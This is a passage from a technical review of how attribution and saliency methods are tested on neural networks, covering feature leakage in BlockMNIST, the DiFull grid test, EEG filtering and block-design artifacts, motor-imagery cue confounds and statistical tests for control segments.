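Rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve for gradient saliency on a TCN from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box was fixed in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The improvement is useful, though the maps still have many errors. Rescaling requires up to 2,550 extra maps per example on a 50-by-50 grid.

The method may work better on these datasets than on real recordings. In the published formula, masking a feature sets it to zero at every time step, so the feature gets a single relevance score for the whole series. That works well for a single box. But if one brain region matters early in the task and another matters late, multiplying feature relevance by time relevance also gives high scores to the first region late in the task and the second region early.

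More seriously, the method measures changes in the map instead of changes in the output. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so masking a time step never changes the gradient saliency map. Rescaling then gives every reading a score of zero. The linear classifier in the first section would pass the negative control, even though it puts a weight of 2 on a rest reading. A positive control would catch this, because the task readings would also score zero.

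### Motifs and an unmarked offset

Some newer benchmarks hide short patterns, or motifs, in a series and mark where they are. In *CoLaX*, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) study motifs whose meaning depends on the rest of the series. For example, a spike in a heartbeat recording may mean something different during exercise than at rest. Their explainer, CoLaX, takes this context into account. They tested it on transformers, using four synthetic datasets with marked spans, some taken from earlier work on the explainer ShapeX. CoLaX improved the area under the precision–recall curve by an average of 30% over the strongest alternative.

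If context changes what a motif means, the context is relevant too. Suppose a bump signals a fault in a calm series but is normal in a volatile one. A network has to use both the bump and the calm stretch to detect the fault, and changing either would change its answer. If only the bump were marked as relevant, correctly assigning importance to the calm stretch would count as an error.

CoLaX would rarely make that "error" because it computes Shapley values only for stretches that resemble motifs it has learned, and gives everything else a score of zero. It never alters the other parts of the series, so it doesn't test whether they matter. A rest period that resembled no motif would get a score of zero even if the classifier depended on it heavily. As with the zero padding in the previous section, passing this test is therefore little evidence that the explanation is correct.

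AnchorMoE (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a classifier with a built-in explanation. It cuts a series into patches, sends each patch to specialised subnetworks and adds up the patches' contributions to get its answer, so the contributions are exact rather than estimated afterwards. A gate scales down patches that seem unreliable. Xie and colleagues point out that a model with an exact explanation can still rely on background noise, and they built synthetic series with distractors to test for this.

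The series contain an offset that varies with the class, but the annotations of informative spans don't include it. The scoring therefore treats it as irrelevant, even though it can help predict the class.

In a made-up example, a series has 50 readings with independent noise of variance 1. In a marked span of ten readings, the signal adds 1 for one class and subtracts 1 for the other. The offset shifts every reading by a further 0.2 in the same direction. A classifier that saw only the 40 unmarked readings would be right about 90% of the time. The best classifier for the whole series gives each unmarked reading a weight of 0.2 and each marked one a weight of 1.2, so the unmarked part gets 40% of the gradient saliency. A faithful map would therefore score worse than one that left out the offset.

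Leaving the offset unmarked makes sense if the aim is to find classifiers that rely on the intended pattern rather than on shortcuts. The score then measures which evidence the classifier uses, and a low score is not evidence that the explanation is inaccurate. AnchorMoE's gate could also raise the score by discarding weak evidence, such as a small offset, even when that evidence is real. Benchmark builders can detect such an offset by training a separate classifier on the unmarked part, as a tester would with a rest period.

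### A null block beside a digit

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, an image dataset that comes closer to providing an ideal control segment. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. The signal block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the null block shows a square with two diagonals. The null block has the same design whatever the digit, so it adds no information about the digit beyond what the signal block provides.

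Shah and colleagues trained a simple fully connected network and a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to tell the digits apart. Both reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. Setting the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, yet gradient saliency highlighted the null block as well as the digit. The researchers also trained robust versions of both networks using adversarial training, which means training on images altered to mislead the network. In those versions, gradient saliency highlighted only the digit.

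Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to feature leakage, in which an attribution map shows informative features where they occur in other inputs but not in this one. The digit is sometimes on top, so the network has to respond to strokes there. Even when the null block is on top, adding a few digit-like strokes to it would change the output. The gradient correctly measures this sensitivity, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the null block was evidence for the answer.

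### The proof of feature leakage

In a small version of the problem, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining nine are 0. The classifier S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ is always right. Whatever the input, its gradient is 1 for the first five numbers and 0 for the last five. Gradient saliency therefore assigns 20% of the importance to the number that carries the signal and 80% to four numbers that are 0.

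A linear classifier can't avoid this because its gradient is the same for every input. A nonlinear network could, so Shah and colleagues asked whether training would make it do so. In their theorem, the input has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal plus a little noise, and the others contain only noise.

The proof starts from an earlier result about networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. If training converges, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, meaning one whose least certain correct answer is as far as possible from being wrong. Shah and colleagues prove that, when the noise is small enough, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has the same positive size in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. For any input, this gradient shows where signals can occur but not where the signal is in that input.

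The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not that every maximum-margin classifier behaves this way. The experiments partly address this question by testing trained networks. Networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-number problem, classified every test example correctly and had equal gradients at all five possible positions. After adversarial training, which allowed each number to change by up to 0.35, the gradient identified the actual signal.

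Adversarial training could help here. Changing all five numbers by 0.35 against the signal takes the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the linear classifier misclassifies the input. A more robust classifier could ignore any number between −0.5 and 0.5 and count only the excess beyond that range. The same attack would leave the signal at 0.65, still above the threshold, and the empty positions would contribute nothing. The gradient of this classifier is zero at the empty positions, so the leakage disappears.

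Gradient times input would also give a perfect map of the linear classifier, but only because the empty positions contain exactly zero. The null block in BlockMNIST has lines in it. Shah and colleagues tried integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion and two other methods on the ordinary networks, and all five highlighted the null block.

The occlusion result means that parts of the null block affected the network's score, even though replacing the whole block hardly ever changed the predicted digit. With accuracy near 100%, the score can probably change a lot before the prediction does. Shah and colleagues conclude that the predictions rest solely on the signal block, but comparing scores before and after the replacement would test this better than comparing predicted digits.

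Leakage may affect ordinary photographs too. Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. For ordinary ResNets on two photograph datasets, the large-gradient pixels were less useful than the small-gradient ones when fewer than 40% of pixels remained. For robust networks, the large-gradient pixels were more useful. These results are consistent with leakage, but nobody knows which pixels the original networks used, so other explanations are possible.

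### When the digit is always on top

In a variant called BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always in the top block. The maps for the same ordinary networks were then clean, and so were those from all five other attribution methods. The networks had learned to use only the top block. When Shah and colleagues gave them images with the digit at the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance.

A rest period that always comes last is like the null block in BlockMNIST-Top. Task activity never occurs in those time steps, so a network is unlikely to become sensitive to it there. An attribution method could pass this control and still show severe leakage in recordings where the timing of the task varies, as it usually does in practice, for example when a classifier must detect a seizure that could start at any moment.

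The 2019 LSTM may be an exception because an LSTM applies the same weights at every time step. It could respond to task-like activity at the end of a recording even if it had never been trained on any there. Some of the importance it gave to the rest period could therefore have been leakage. But the importance was also concentrated at the end when the recordings contained no rest, which leakage doesn't explain.

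Training a network with the rest segment in random places, as advised earlier, also creates the conditions for leakage. To check for this, a tester can train a second network with the rest segment in a fixed place. If the segment gets high scores only in the first network, leakage is a likely cause. Two replacements in that network would help confirm this: swapping the segment for a different stretch of rest should barely change the output, while swapping it for a piece of the task should change the output a lot.

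### Repairing the model

Some researchers treat leakage as a fault in the network. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit a trained network so that an image with an unwanted feature produces the same internal activity as a cleaned version of that image. Each edit makes a small, restricted change to the weights of one layer. The static version always edits the last convolutional layer, while the dynamic version uses integrated gradients to choose the layer.

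| Network on BlockMNIST | Accuracy | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.17% | 3.597 |
| Trained with a penalty on unstable attributions | 94.14% | 3.417 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 98.67% | 2.929 |
| Static edit, one cleaned image | 98.97% | 2.655 |
| Dynamic edit, one cleaned image | 99.03% | 2.417 |

The best edit removed about a third of the measured leakage and barely reduced accuracy. That is impressive for a single cleaned image, but most of the leakage remained.

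Yang and colleagues describe leakage as a network relying on uninformative parts of the image. Shah and colleagues found that removing the null block almost never changed a prediction, so "relying" is probably too strong. The network was sensitive to what could appear in the null block, but the crossed square itself seldom affected a prediction. The edit may have reduced that sensitivity, which would be a real change to the network, but a lower leakage score doesn't show that the original network used the null block to reach its answers. As with adversarial training, the clean map also describes the new network, not the original.

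### Cells that can't affect the output

A researcher can be sure that a region is model-irrelevant by removing every path from it to the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele did this with grids of four photographs in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), which extends their 2022 paper.

Rao and colleagues started from an existing test, the grid pointing game, which is the image counterpart of the hybrid documents. A network processes the whole grid, and an explanation for one photograph's class should put its positive importance inside that photograph's cell. An explanation that spread importance evenly would put 25% of it there. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. Even so, one grid contained two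 breeds of dog, and features of one dog influenced the score for the other's breed. Importance on the first dog was therefore correct when explaining that score, but the test counted it as a mistake.

The DiFull test runs each photograph in the grid through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own final classifier. A photograph in one cell therefore cannot influence the score for another, so any importance assigned outside the cell being scored is an error. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, which helps catch methods that highlight anything resembling that class, whether or not the network used it.

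A less artificial version, DiPart, gives each cell its own classifier but runs the convolutional layers over the whole grid, so features near a border can still affect the neighbouring cell's score. The results were similar to DiFull's.

Gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients performed almost perfectly on DiFull, and occlusion also did well, as expected of methods that satisfy the Dummy axiom.

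Grad-CAM and several related methods failed by highlighting both photographs of the repeated class. Grad-CAM takes a feature detected in a late layer, averages the gradient for that feature over the whole image and multiplies the feature's strength at each place by this average. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in both cells, but the output depends only on the first. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5 and both cells get a score of 0.5, even though the second can't affect the output. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradient, avoided the problem. Grad-CAM would make the same mistake with a time series if it averaged the gradient over time steps, giving importance to any part of a rest period that resembled the task.

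RISE also failed. It repeatedly covers random parts of the image and credits the visible pixels when the class score is high, so a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it happens to be visible together with important ones. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 random masks per image, and the maps were noisy for about half the images.

LRP passed, but it may give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function in different ways. Rao and colleagues show that some ways of rewriting the network can lead LRP to give high scores to pixels with no influence on the output.

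DiFull is good at catching methods that violate the Dummy axiom but is little help in judging methods that satisfy it. Rao and colleagues call it a necessary test but not a sufficient one, since it can't show whether the importance inside the right cell is correct. It also can't detect leakage or vanishing saliency. Someone could build a time-series version by training an LSTM on the 38 task steps of a brain scan and attaching ten rest steps that it never receives. Gradient saliency would give the rest steps exactly zero importance and pass, even if it showed importance only near the end of the task steps.

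The ordinary grid test was much harder for the gradient methods. When Rao and colleagues applied them to the input pixels, positive scores were nearly as common outside the right cell as inside. At the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM, which people normally apply only at that layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining a smaller part of the network. For the same reason, a comparison on a control segment should score all methods at the same layer.

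Blurring the maps also improved the input-level results for integrated gradients. On one network, a wide blur made them better than Grad-CAM's results at its usual layer. But in a time series, blurring would move importance from the end of a task into the adjacent rest period. A tester who smooths the scores should leave a gap between the task and the rest period, or measure the control segment's share before smoothing.

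### Applying the results to real recordings

Constructed data can prove that a method sometimes fails, but it gives a poor estimate of how often it fails on real recordings. The tests above give conflicting results about which methods are good. Gradient saliency passes DiFull, highlights the null block in BlockMNIST and is close to random for an LSTM on newsgroup posts. To predict its performance on a brain scan, one would need to know which of these situations the scan resembles.

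Real recordings differ from the synthetic ones in ways that directly affect the control. The 2020 benchmark generates each feature's noise independently, whereas breathing, head movement and drowsiness affect many brain regions at once. This shared noise makes rest useful to a network as a baseline. The synthetic signals also start and stop abruptly, while the blood response rises and falls gradually. A method that performs well on the synthetic signals has therefore not been tested on gradual changes, which are the hardest part.

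A compromise is to add an artificial signal to real resting recordings, as the study of electrodes inside one patient's skull did. This keeps the real noise, and the researcher knows where the signal is. The researcher can vary the signal's strength and timing, and make it rise and fall slowly like the blood response. But a network trained to detect an added signal may work quite differently from one trained to tell gambling from a memory task, so a good map of the first is only modest evidence that a map of the second is also good.

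## Rest and silence that turned out to carry the answer

In several real datasets, segments that looked idle turned out to predict the label. Filters, trial order, on-screen instructions and recording habits can all introduce information about the label into such segments, and an attribution method would then be right to highlight them.

### Filters that move signal into the baseline

EEG readings drift slowly for reasons mostly unrelated to the experiment, so researchers usually apply a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes and keeps fast ones. Most experiments also record a short baseline period before each stimulus. If the stimuli come in random order, a person's brain activity during the baseline can't reveal which stimulus is about to appear, so the baseline ought to be an excellent control segment.

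High-pass filtering can make the rest period before a stimulus useless as a negative control. One simple high-pass filter subtracts the average of the surrounding readings from each reading. Suppose a picture of a face evokes a response of 1 for the first second after it appears, a picture of a car evokes no response, and the filter averages over four seconds centred on each reading. Half a second before the face appears, those four seconds already include the whole response, so the average is 0.25 and the filtered reading is −0.25. The filtered reading before a car is 0, so a classifier can tell faces from cars before either has appeared.

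Many researchers then apply baseline correction, which subtracts the average of the baseline period from the whole trial. The table shows a face trial, with the last second before the picture as the baseline. In a car trial, every number would be 0.

| Time from picture | Raw | Filtered | Filtered, then baseline-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 s | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 s | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
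| 4 s | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The correction removes the false difference from the baseline but moves it to later in the trial. A rest period four seconds after the picture would then contain information about the label.

Van Driel, Olivers and Fahrenfort (2021), in *High-pass filtering artifacts in multivariate classification of neural time series data*, found this kind of displacement in real and simulated EEG from a working-memory experiment. Filtering moved decodable patterns into periods without relevant brain activity, and baseline correction could hide the false decoding and shift it to the rest of the trial. Their earlier preprint reported the problem for cut-offs as low as 0.1 Hz. The 2021 version lowers this to 0.05 Hz, which mainly removes changes slower than one cycle every 20 seconds, so even a very gentle filter can cause the problem. EEG researchers already knew that filters distort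 averaged responses. Maess, Schröger and Widmann (2016), in *High-pass filters and baseline correction in M/EEG analysis*, discuss an earlier demonstration that cut-offs above 0.1 Hz create reflections of late responses to language at both earlier and later times.

The leaked signal in the table has the opposite sign to the response, so a classifier trained on the response and applied to the baseline would score below chance. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* suggests that such sign reversals may explain much of the below-chance accuracy that researchers see when they train a classifier at one time and test it at another. Accuracy well below chance therefore suggests that the segment contains information.

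A causal filter averages only over past readings, so it keeps the response out of the baseline before the picture. But with a four-second average, the readings from one to four seconds after the picture would all be −0.25. The response can therefore still spread into a rest period after the task, which is where the 2019 brain-scan test had its control.

Van Driel and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the slow drift, leaving out the parts of each trial in which the brain is responding to something, and then subtracting the curve. In their tests, this removed the drift without moving any signal. Fitting the curve to the whole trial moved signal because the curve bent towards the response. For clean recordings with strong signals, they say, removing the drift may be unnecessary.

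### Which preprocessing choices caused false decoding

Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2024), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, applied each of 2,592 preprocessing pipelines to seven standard EEG experiments with 40 participants. In one analysis, they trained a separate classifier for each moment of the trial. They counted a baseline artifact when a run of moments with above-chance classification extended into the baseline period.

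Three preprocessing choices made baseline artifacts more likely in most experiments: linear detrending, which fits a straight line to each trial and subtracts it; a 6 Hz low-pass filter, which smooths the signal over time; and leaving out baseline correction. A 0.5 Hz high-pass filter also made them more likely in some experiments. The artifacts were more common in experiments with large brain responses, such as the response to one's own mistakes, as one would expect if the response leaks into the baseline. Removing eye and muscle activity tended to make them less common. Kessler and colleagues also used non-causal filters, which use later readings, and name them as a likely contributor.

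Subtracting a straight-line trend from each trial can carry information about the response into the baseline. Suppose a trial runs from one second before a picture appears to one second after, with readings of 0 before the picture and 1 after. The best-fitting line rises from −0.25 at the start to 0.5 when the picture appears. Subtracting it leaves baseline readings that fall from 0.25 to −0.5, although the original readings there were all 0. In trials without a response, the baseline stays at 0.

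Baseline correction made false decoding in the baseline rarer, but the face example shows that it can do so by moving the false signal elsewhere in the trial. A clean baseline after correction is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the trial is clean. In *Decoding the content of working memory in school-aged children*, researchers looked for above-chance decoding before and after correction, following a recommendation by van Driel and colleagues.

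Kessler and colleagues' statistical test can't locate the exact start of a run, so some runs that barely reached into the baseline may not have been real artifacts. More worryingly, the artifacts appeared especially in pipelines with high decoding performance, so a researcher who chooses the most accurate pipeline is more likely to choose one that spreads the signal into the baseline. An attribution method that then highlights the baseline would correctly reflect the filtered data.

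### One class per block

The order of the trials can also put information about the answer into idle stretches, even before any processing. Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object and trained an LSTM to identify the kind from the EEG. They reported 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But each person saw all 50 photographs of one kind in a row, for half a second each, with a ten-second blank between kinds. They then divided the trials from every block between the training and test sets.

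Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that the LSTM had learned to recognise the block. EEG has slow components that stay similar for minutes, so a test trial resembles the training trials from the same block whatever is on the screen. They ran the original code on the original recordings and got these results:

| Test | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original division into training and test trials | 93.7% |
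| One moment from each trial, chosen at random | 92.9% |
| Frequencies below 14 Hz filtered out | 32.4% |
| Training on five people, testing on the sixth | 2.7% |

The second row is the strongest evidence. The brain's response to a picture changes a lot over half a second, so a classifier that relied on it should do much worse with a single randomly chosen moment, but this one did almost as well. The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because people's responses to the same object may differ too much for a classifier to transfer between people.

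Li and colleagues therefore made new recordings in which each block contained a random mixture of objects. Every classifier they tried performed at chance in identifying the objects. They then gave all trials in a block the same made-up label, unrelated to the pictures. Without filtering, some classifiers recovered these labels almost perfectly. This is a negative control because the trials in a block had only their timing in common.

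The published version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021), has new recordings from six people instead of one. It also includes a test in which a classifier was trained on unfiltered data from one run and tested on another run by the same person. When the classes appeared in the same order in both runs, accuracy fell steeply but stayed above chance. When the order changed, accuracy fell to chance. Some of the signal therefore seems to depend on how much time has passed since the recording began.

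The reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), disputes how large the effect is. In its experiments, made-up labels for blocks of mixed pictures also inflated accuracy, but by less than 10%, compared with roughly 50% in the recordings of Li and colleagues. According to the reply, correlations in EEG last for seconds rather than minutes, and Li and colleagues' design exaggerates them. Recording length may matter, because Li and colleagues recorded everything in one session, while the original experiment had four shorter ones. Still, the first two rows of the table come from the original recordings, so a problem with the newer ones can't explain them. The disagreement is good evidence that the size of the confound varies between laboratories, and that nobody should assume it is small.

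The drift would continue while the screen was blank, so a classifier trained on the ten-second blanks could probably identify the neighbouring block, and hence the class, even if the person had stopped thinking about the pictures. An attribution map that gave importance to the blanks could therefore be correct, even though it would look absurd.

The 2019 brain-scan test avoided the simplest version of this problem by using people who were not in the training data. But if everyone in a study does the tasks in the same order, slow changes that most people share, such as growing tiredness, could still link a rest period to a task.

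### The half-second after the arrow

In motor-imagery experiments, people imagine moving their left or right hand, usually to train a computer to carry out commands from brain activity. An arrow on the screen shows which hand they should imagine moving. The imagined movement lasts several seconds, so someone might well use the first half-second, while the person is still taking in the arrow, as a control segment.

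In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested what that half-second contributes. They trained classifiers on windows that started with the arrow and on windows of the same length that started half a second later. They used two datasets, one with 85 usable participants and the other with 54. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the earlier window added when the researchers tested the classifiers on new people.

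| Classifier | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet, a convolutional network | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE, a large pretrained transformer | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| CSP+LDA, the standard method | −3.2 | −3.3 |

CSP+LDA finds combinations of electrodes whose signal is stronger for one hand than the other, averages that strength over the whole window and applies a linear classifier. When the researchers trained and tested it on the same person, as is usual, using the earlier window did not change accuracy in the first dataset and slightly lowered it in the second.

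The attribution maps showed where the deep networks' advantage came from. For DeepConvNet on the first dataset, gradient saliency peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared. That time step received 0.62% of the total importance, about six times an even share. Two of the 27 electrodes, P3 and P4, towards the back of the head, together received 30%. When the window started later, the importance spread over the whole trial, and the most important electrodes were C3 and C4, which lie over the brain areas that control the hands. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave similar maps.

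Plausibility alone is a poor reason to believe these maps, but other evidence supports them. The average brain response to a left arrow differed from the response to a right arrow at about 0.2 seconds in the first dataset and 0.1 seconds in the second. The difference was clearer in the people whose accuracy gained most from the earlier window. Trocellier and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a linear classifier, using only readings from around the cue, identified the side with 88.75% accuracy when the cue appeared on one half of the screen. Its most useful readings began about 50 milliseconds before the cue, too early to be a response to it, so filtering or smoothing may have spread the signal there too.

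The maps were less reliable for deciding how to remove the problem. The researchers retrained DeepConvNet without P3, P4 and the electrode between them, and the earlier window still added 9.2 points. Voltages spread through the head, so other electrodes pick up the same response. Only starting the window later removed the problem. REVE's maps also had peaks about one second apart with all three methods, possibly because the model cuts its input into one-second pieces. A short control segment could score high just because it fell on one of those peaks.

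The difference between the deep networks and the standard method, CSP+LDA, is real but hard to interpret. CSP+LDA received only frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz, while the deep networks received everything from 0.5 to 40 Hz. Responses to a picture are mostly low-frequency, so filtering had probably removed much of the arrow's effect from the CSP+LDA input. CSP+LDA also averages over time, which makes it poorly suited to detecting a brief response. We can't separate these explanations from this experiment, though training a deep network on 8 to 30 Hz would have helped.

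The response to the arrow is genuine brain activity, so a network that uses it is relying on a real pattern in the data. The network would still be useless to someone who wants to control a wheelchair with it, because no arrow would appear during use.

### Recognising the dataset

Sometimes the whole recording shows where it came from. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested five EEG foundation models, networks that other researchers had pretrained on large collections of recordings. Zare kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. Results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

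For all five models, a linear classifier could tell which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000. The score stayed at 1.000 when Zare reduced each network's output to 50 numbers and when both datasets contributed the same number of recordings. With shuffled dataset labels, the average AUROC fell to between 0.488 and 0.506, so the perfect score did not arise because the classifier was flexible enough to fit any labels.

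One dataset came from a Western source and the other from a Korean hospital, but REVE also separated two Western datasets. Differences in overall signal strength or mains frequency did not fully explain the result. Because equipment, patients and procedures all differed at once, the test can't show which of these differences the models detect.

Each of Zare's main medical tests used a single dataset, so this ability could not directly raise the scores. It would matter in a study that took patients from one hospital and healthy volunteers from another. Any ten seconds of recording could then reveal the diagnosis, so no rest period from those recordings would be a valid control.

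Zare's protocol also tests whether a model's advantage on a medical task comes from what it learned in pretraining. It compares the model with strong classifiers built on simple features, with the same network given random weights, and with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. A fourth control adapts the model to a task with scrambled labels before testing it. On the Korean recordings, where the task was to distinguish normal ageing, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, the five models scored between 0.527 and 0.677, while simple features scored 0.734. In a separate comparison, REVE scored 0.667 with random weights and 0.570 with pretrained weights.

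REVE did better at detecting epileptic seizures in children, scoring 0.793, compared with 0.739 for the strongest simple features and 0.691 for random weights. The pretraining seems to have helped, but the 95% interval for REVE's lead over the simple features ran from −0.36 to 11.22 percentage points, so it may have no lead at all. The non-seizure examples came from the same recordings as the seizures, so a model couldn't succeed merely by recognising the recording. Choosing control segments this way would be useful for the same reason.

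### Silence in speech recordings

Speech researchers have found the same problem in the parts of a recording where nobody speaks. ASVspoof is a public collection of genuine and artificial speech for training detectors of fake voices. Müller and colleagues reported in 2021 that its genuine clips tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the fake ones. A classifier could therefore do much better than chance from the length of the silence alone. In 2024 Liu and colleagues found that the non-speech segments of a well-known set of interviews were enough to detect which speakers had Alzheimer's disease. The same approach did much worse on other recordings, which suggests that it relied on something about how the interviews were recorded.

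Silence could also carry legitimate information, because someone with dementia may pause for longer while searching for a word. A high attribution on a pause doesn't show whether the classifier is using the pause's length, background noise or editing. One could replace the sound inside each pause with silence from another recording, keeping the length the same. If accuracy fell, the classifier was probably using the background noise. If accuracy didn't fall, the classifier might still be using the length of the pauses.

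The swap test from the first section has the same weakness. When the label depends on how long a silence lasts, replacing that silence with another of equal length preserves the useful information. The tester also has to change the length, for example by trimming every clip to start at the first word.

### Training on the segment alone

The segment-only check from the first section would reveal leaked signal in a baseline, drift in a blank period, or a diagnostic silence, if the check matches the main experiment closely enough.

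The test of a segment has to use the same division into training and test data as the main classifier. If the main classifier trains and tests on trials from the same blocks, as in the photograph experiment, but the segment is tested on new people, accuracy on the segment could be at chance even though the main classifier can use it very well. The stricter division is better for finding out whether a result generalises, but it doesn't show whether the main classifier could have used the segment. The filtering has to match too, because a segment that is empty in the raw data can be informative in the version that the main classifier receives.

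The result also depends on the classifier. Someone who tested the half-second after the arrow with CSP+LDA might find nothing and conclude that the period was irrelevant, even though a deep network could decode the arrow's direction from it. In experiments by Kessler and colleagues, classifiers trained at single moments did badly on unprocessed data, but a neural network given whole trials did well. The safest choice is to use the same type of network as in the main experiment, plus a simpler classifier in case that network is hard to train on short inputs.

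A tester needs about 1,700 independent test recordings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 53% on a two-way task, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Trials from the same block or person don't count as independent, so a thousand trials from ten people may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

Even with unlimited data, this check would miss a baseline that acts as a suppressor variable.

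### Changing the preprocessing

Repeating the segment-only check under different preprocessing can show whether the information was in the original recording. If a baseline predicts the label after filtering but not before, the filter is the likely cause. The control segment can also be cut out first and filtered separately, so that the filter can't spread task signal into it. Filtering a short segment distorts its edges, but that distortion can't carry information from the other side of the cut.

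A comparison of preprocessing pipelines needs at least one version without a high-pass filter. In *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one pipeline and then tested it on the same EEG trials processed in 128 different ways. On a four-way motor-imagery task, an average of 42% of its predictions changed, compared with only 2.6% on a task with a strong, well-known brain response. This is a good measure of how fragile the predictions are, but all 128 pipelines used a high-pass filter at either 0.1 or 0.5 Hz. Van Driel and colleagues found displaced signal with cutoffs of 0.1 Hz and lower, so a baseline could look informative in all 128 versions only because of filtering.

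It also needs a new classifier trained for each version. Otherwise accuracy may drop only because the classifier was not trained on the new kind of input, which is probably part of why so many predictions changed in the motor-imagery task.

Preprocessing doesn't reliably remove information that was already in the recording. After Li and colleagues removed the slow frequencies in the photograph experiment, accuracy was still 32%, about 13 times what guessing would give. The response to an arrow also remains after any filter that keeps its frequencies. A tester who saw the same result with every preprocessing pipeline might wrongly conclude that the segment reflected the imagined movement.

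### Testing on new people, sessions and sites

Testing a classifier on a different session can reveal that it relies on drift specific to one block. If it has instead learned to recognise the hospital where the data were recorded, testing at a different hospital can reveal that. The new session should present the classes in a different order, because repeating the order can preserve part of the false signal, as happened in Li and colleagues' repeated runs.

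But a confound can recur when an experiment is repeated with new people or in another laboratory. The motor-imagery networks did better with the arrow in the window even on people who weren't in the training data, because everyone saw an arrow at the start of every trial. Testing in another laboratory that used similar arrows might not have revealed the problem either. The delay of the blood signal in fMRI would likewise occur on any scanner, and displaced signal would recur if every site used the same filter. A session without arrows, in which people choose which hand to imagine moving and report their choice afterwards, would reveal the networks' reliance on the arrow.

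A fall in accuracy at a new site is also ambiguous, because the segment may have carried either a local artifact or real information that differs between groups of people. The distinction matters little when testing an attribution method on the original classifier. Either way, that classifier could use the segment in the recordings it was trained on, so a high attribution score for the segment may be correct, and the tester needs a different control.

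## Judging a pass or a failure statistically

In the brain-scan test by Ismail and colleagues, the rest period made up 20.8% of each recording but contained over 70% of the LSTM's most salient features, about 3.4 times its share of the recording. How bad this failure is depends on how much the 70% would vary if someone repeated the experiment, and on what share an irrelevant segment would normally get.

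### Counting independent evidence

Treating the 17,280 cells of a map as independent gives an absurd answer. Scattering the top 1,728 cells at random would put about 360 in the rest period, with a standard deviation of 16. The observed count of 1,210 or more would be at least 53 standard deviations above that.

But neighbouring regions and time steps have similar readings, and saliency tends to change smoothly over time. Suppose the top tenth of the cells always forms a solid block five time steps long. The block fits into a 48-step recording in 44 places, and in 7 of them at least four of its five steps are rest. A block placed at random would put 70% or more of the top cells in the rest period 16% of the time, so 70% wouldn't be very surprising for a single map this smooth.

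Averaging over the 183 test subjects does not reduce the error due to variation between training runs, because all their maps come from the same trained network. In a made-up example, the rest period's share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between subjects and 10 between training runs. With 183 subjects and one training run, the variation between subjects contributes an error of about 1.5 points, while the variation between runs contributes 10. Training ten networks would reduce the total error to about 3.5 points, but adding more subjects would barely change it.

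A tester can estimate both kinds of variation by resampling whole training runs and whole subjects, keeping each person's recordings together. Resampling only subjects estimates the uncertainty in one trained network's maps, so a claim about LSTMs in general needs several training runs.

### Moving the segment or shuffling the labels

A null distribution is the range of scores we would expect if there were nothing to find. The simplest way to build one is to slide a ten-step window along the finished maps and record the share of the importance that falls inside it at each of the 39 possible positions. If the rest period, which is the last ten steps, scores highest, the p-value is 1/39, or 0.026. However, any network that favours recent readings would produce this result whatever those steps contained.

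A better approach is to train the network with the rest period at a random place in each recording, as suggested earlier, and average the rest period's share of the attribution over the test recordings. The tester then keeps the same maps, draws a pretend position for each recording in the same way as the real one, and computes the average again. Repeating this thousands of times shows what share ten steps would get if being rest made no difference. A bias towards late steps affects the real and pretend positions equally, so it can't produce a false result.

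The tester can also shuffle the labels by randomly swapping "gambling" and "memory" within each person's pair of recordings, then retrain the network and measure the rest period's share of the attribution again. No part of the recording now predicts the label, but the network can still memorise the training examples, and the rest period is about as useful for that as the task. The result therefore shows what share the last ten steps would get in this design if they were as useful as the other steps.

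For B shuffled networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

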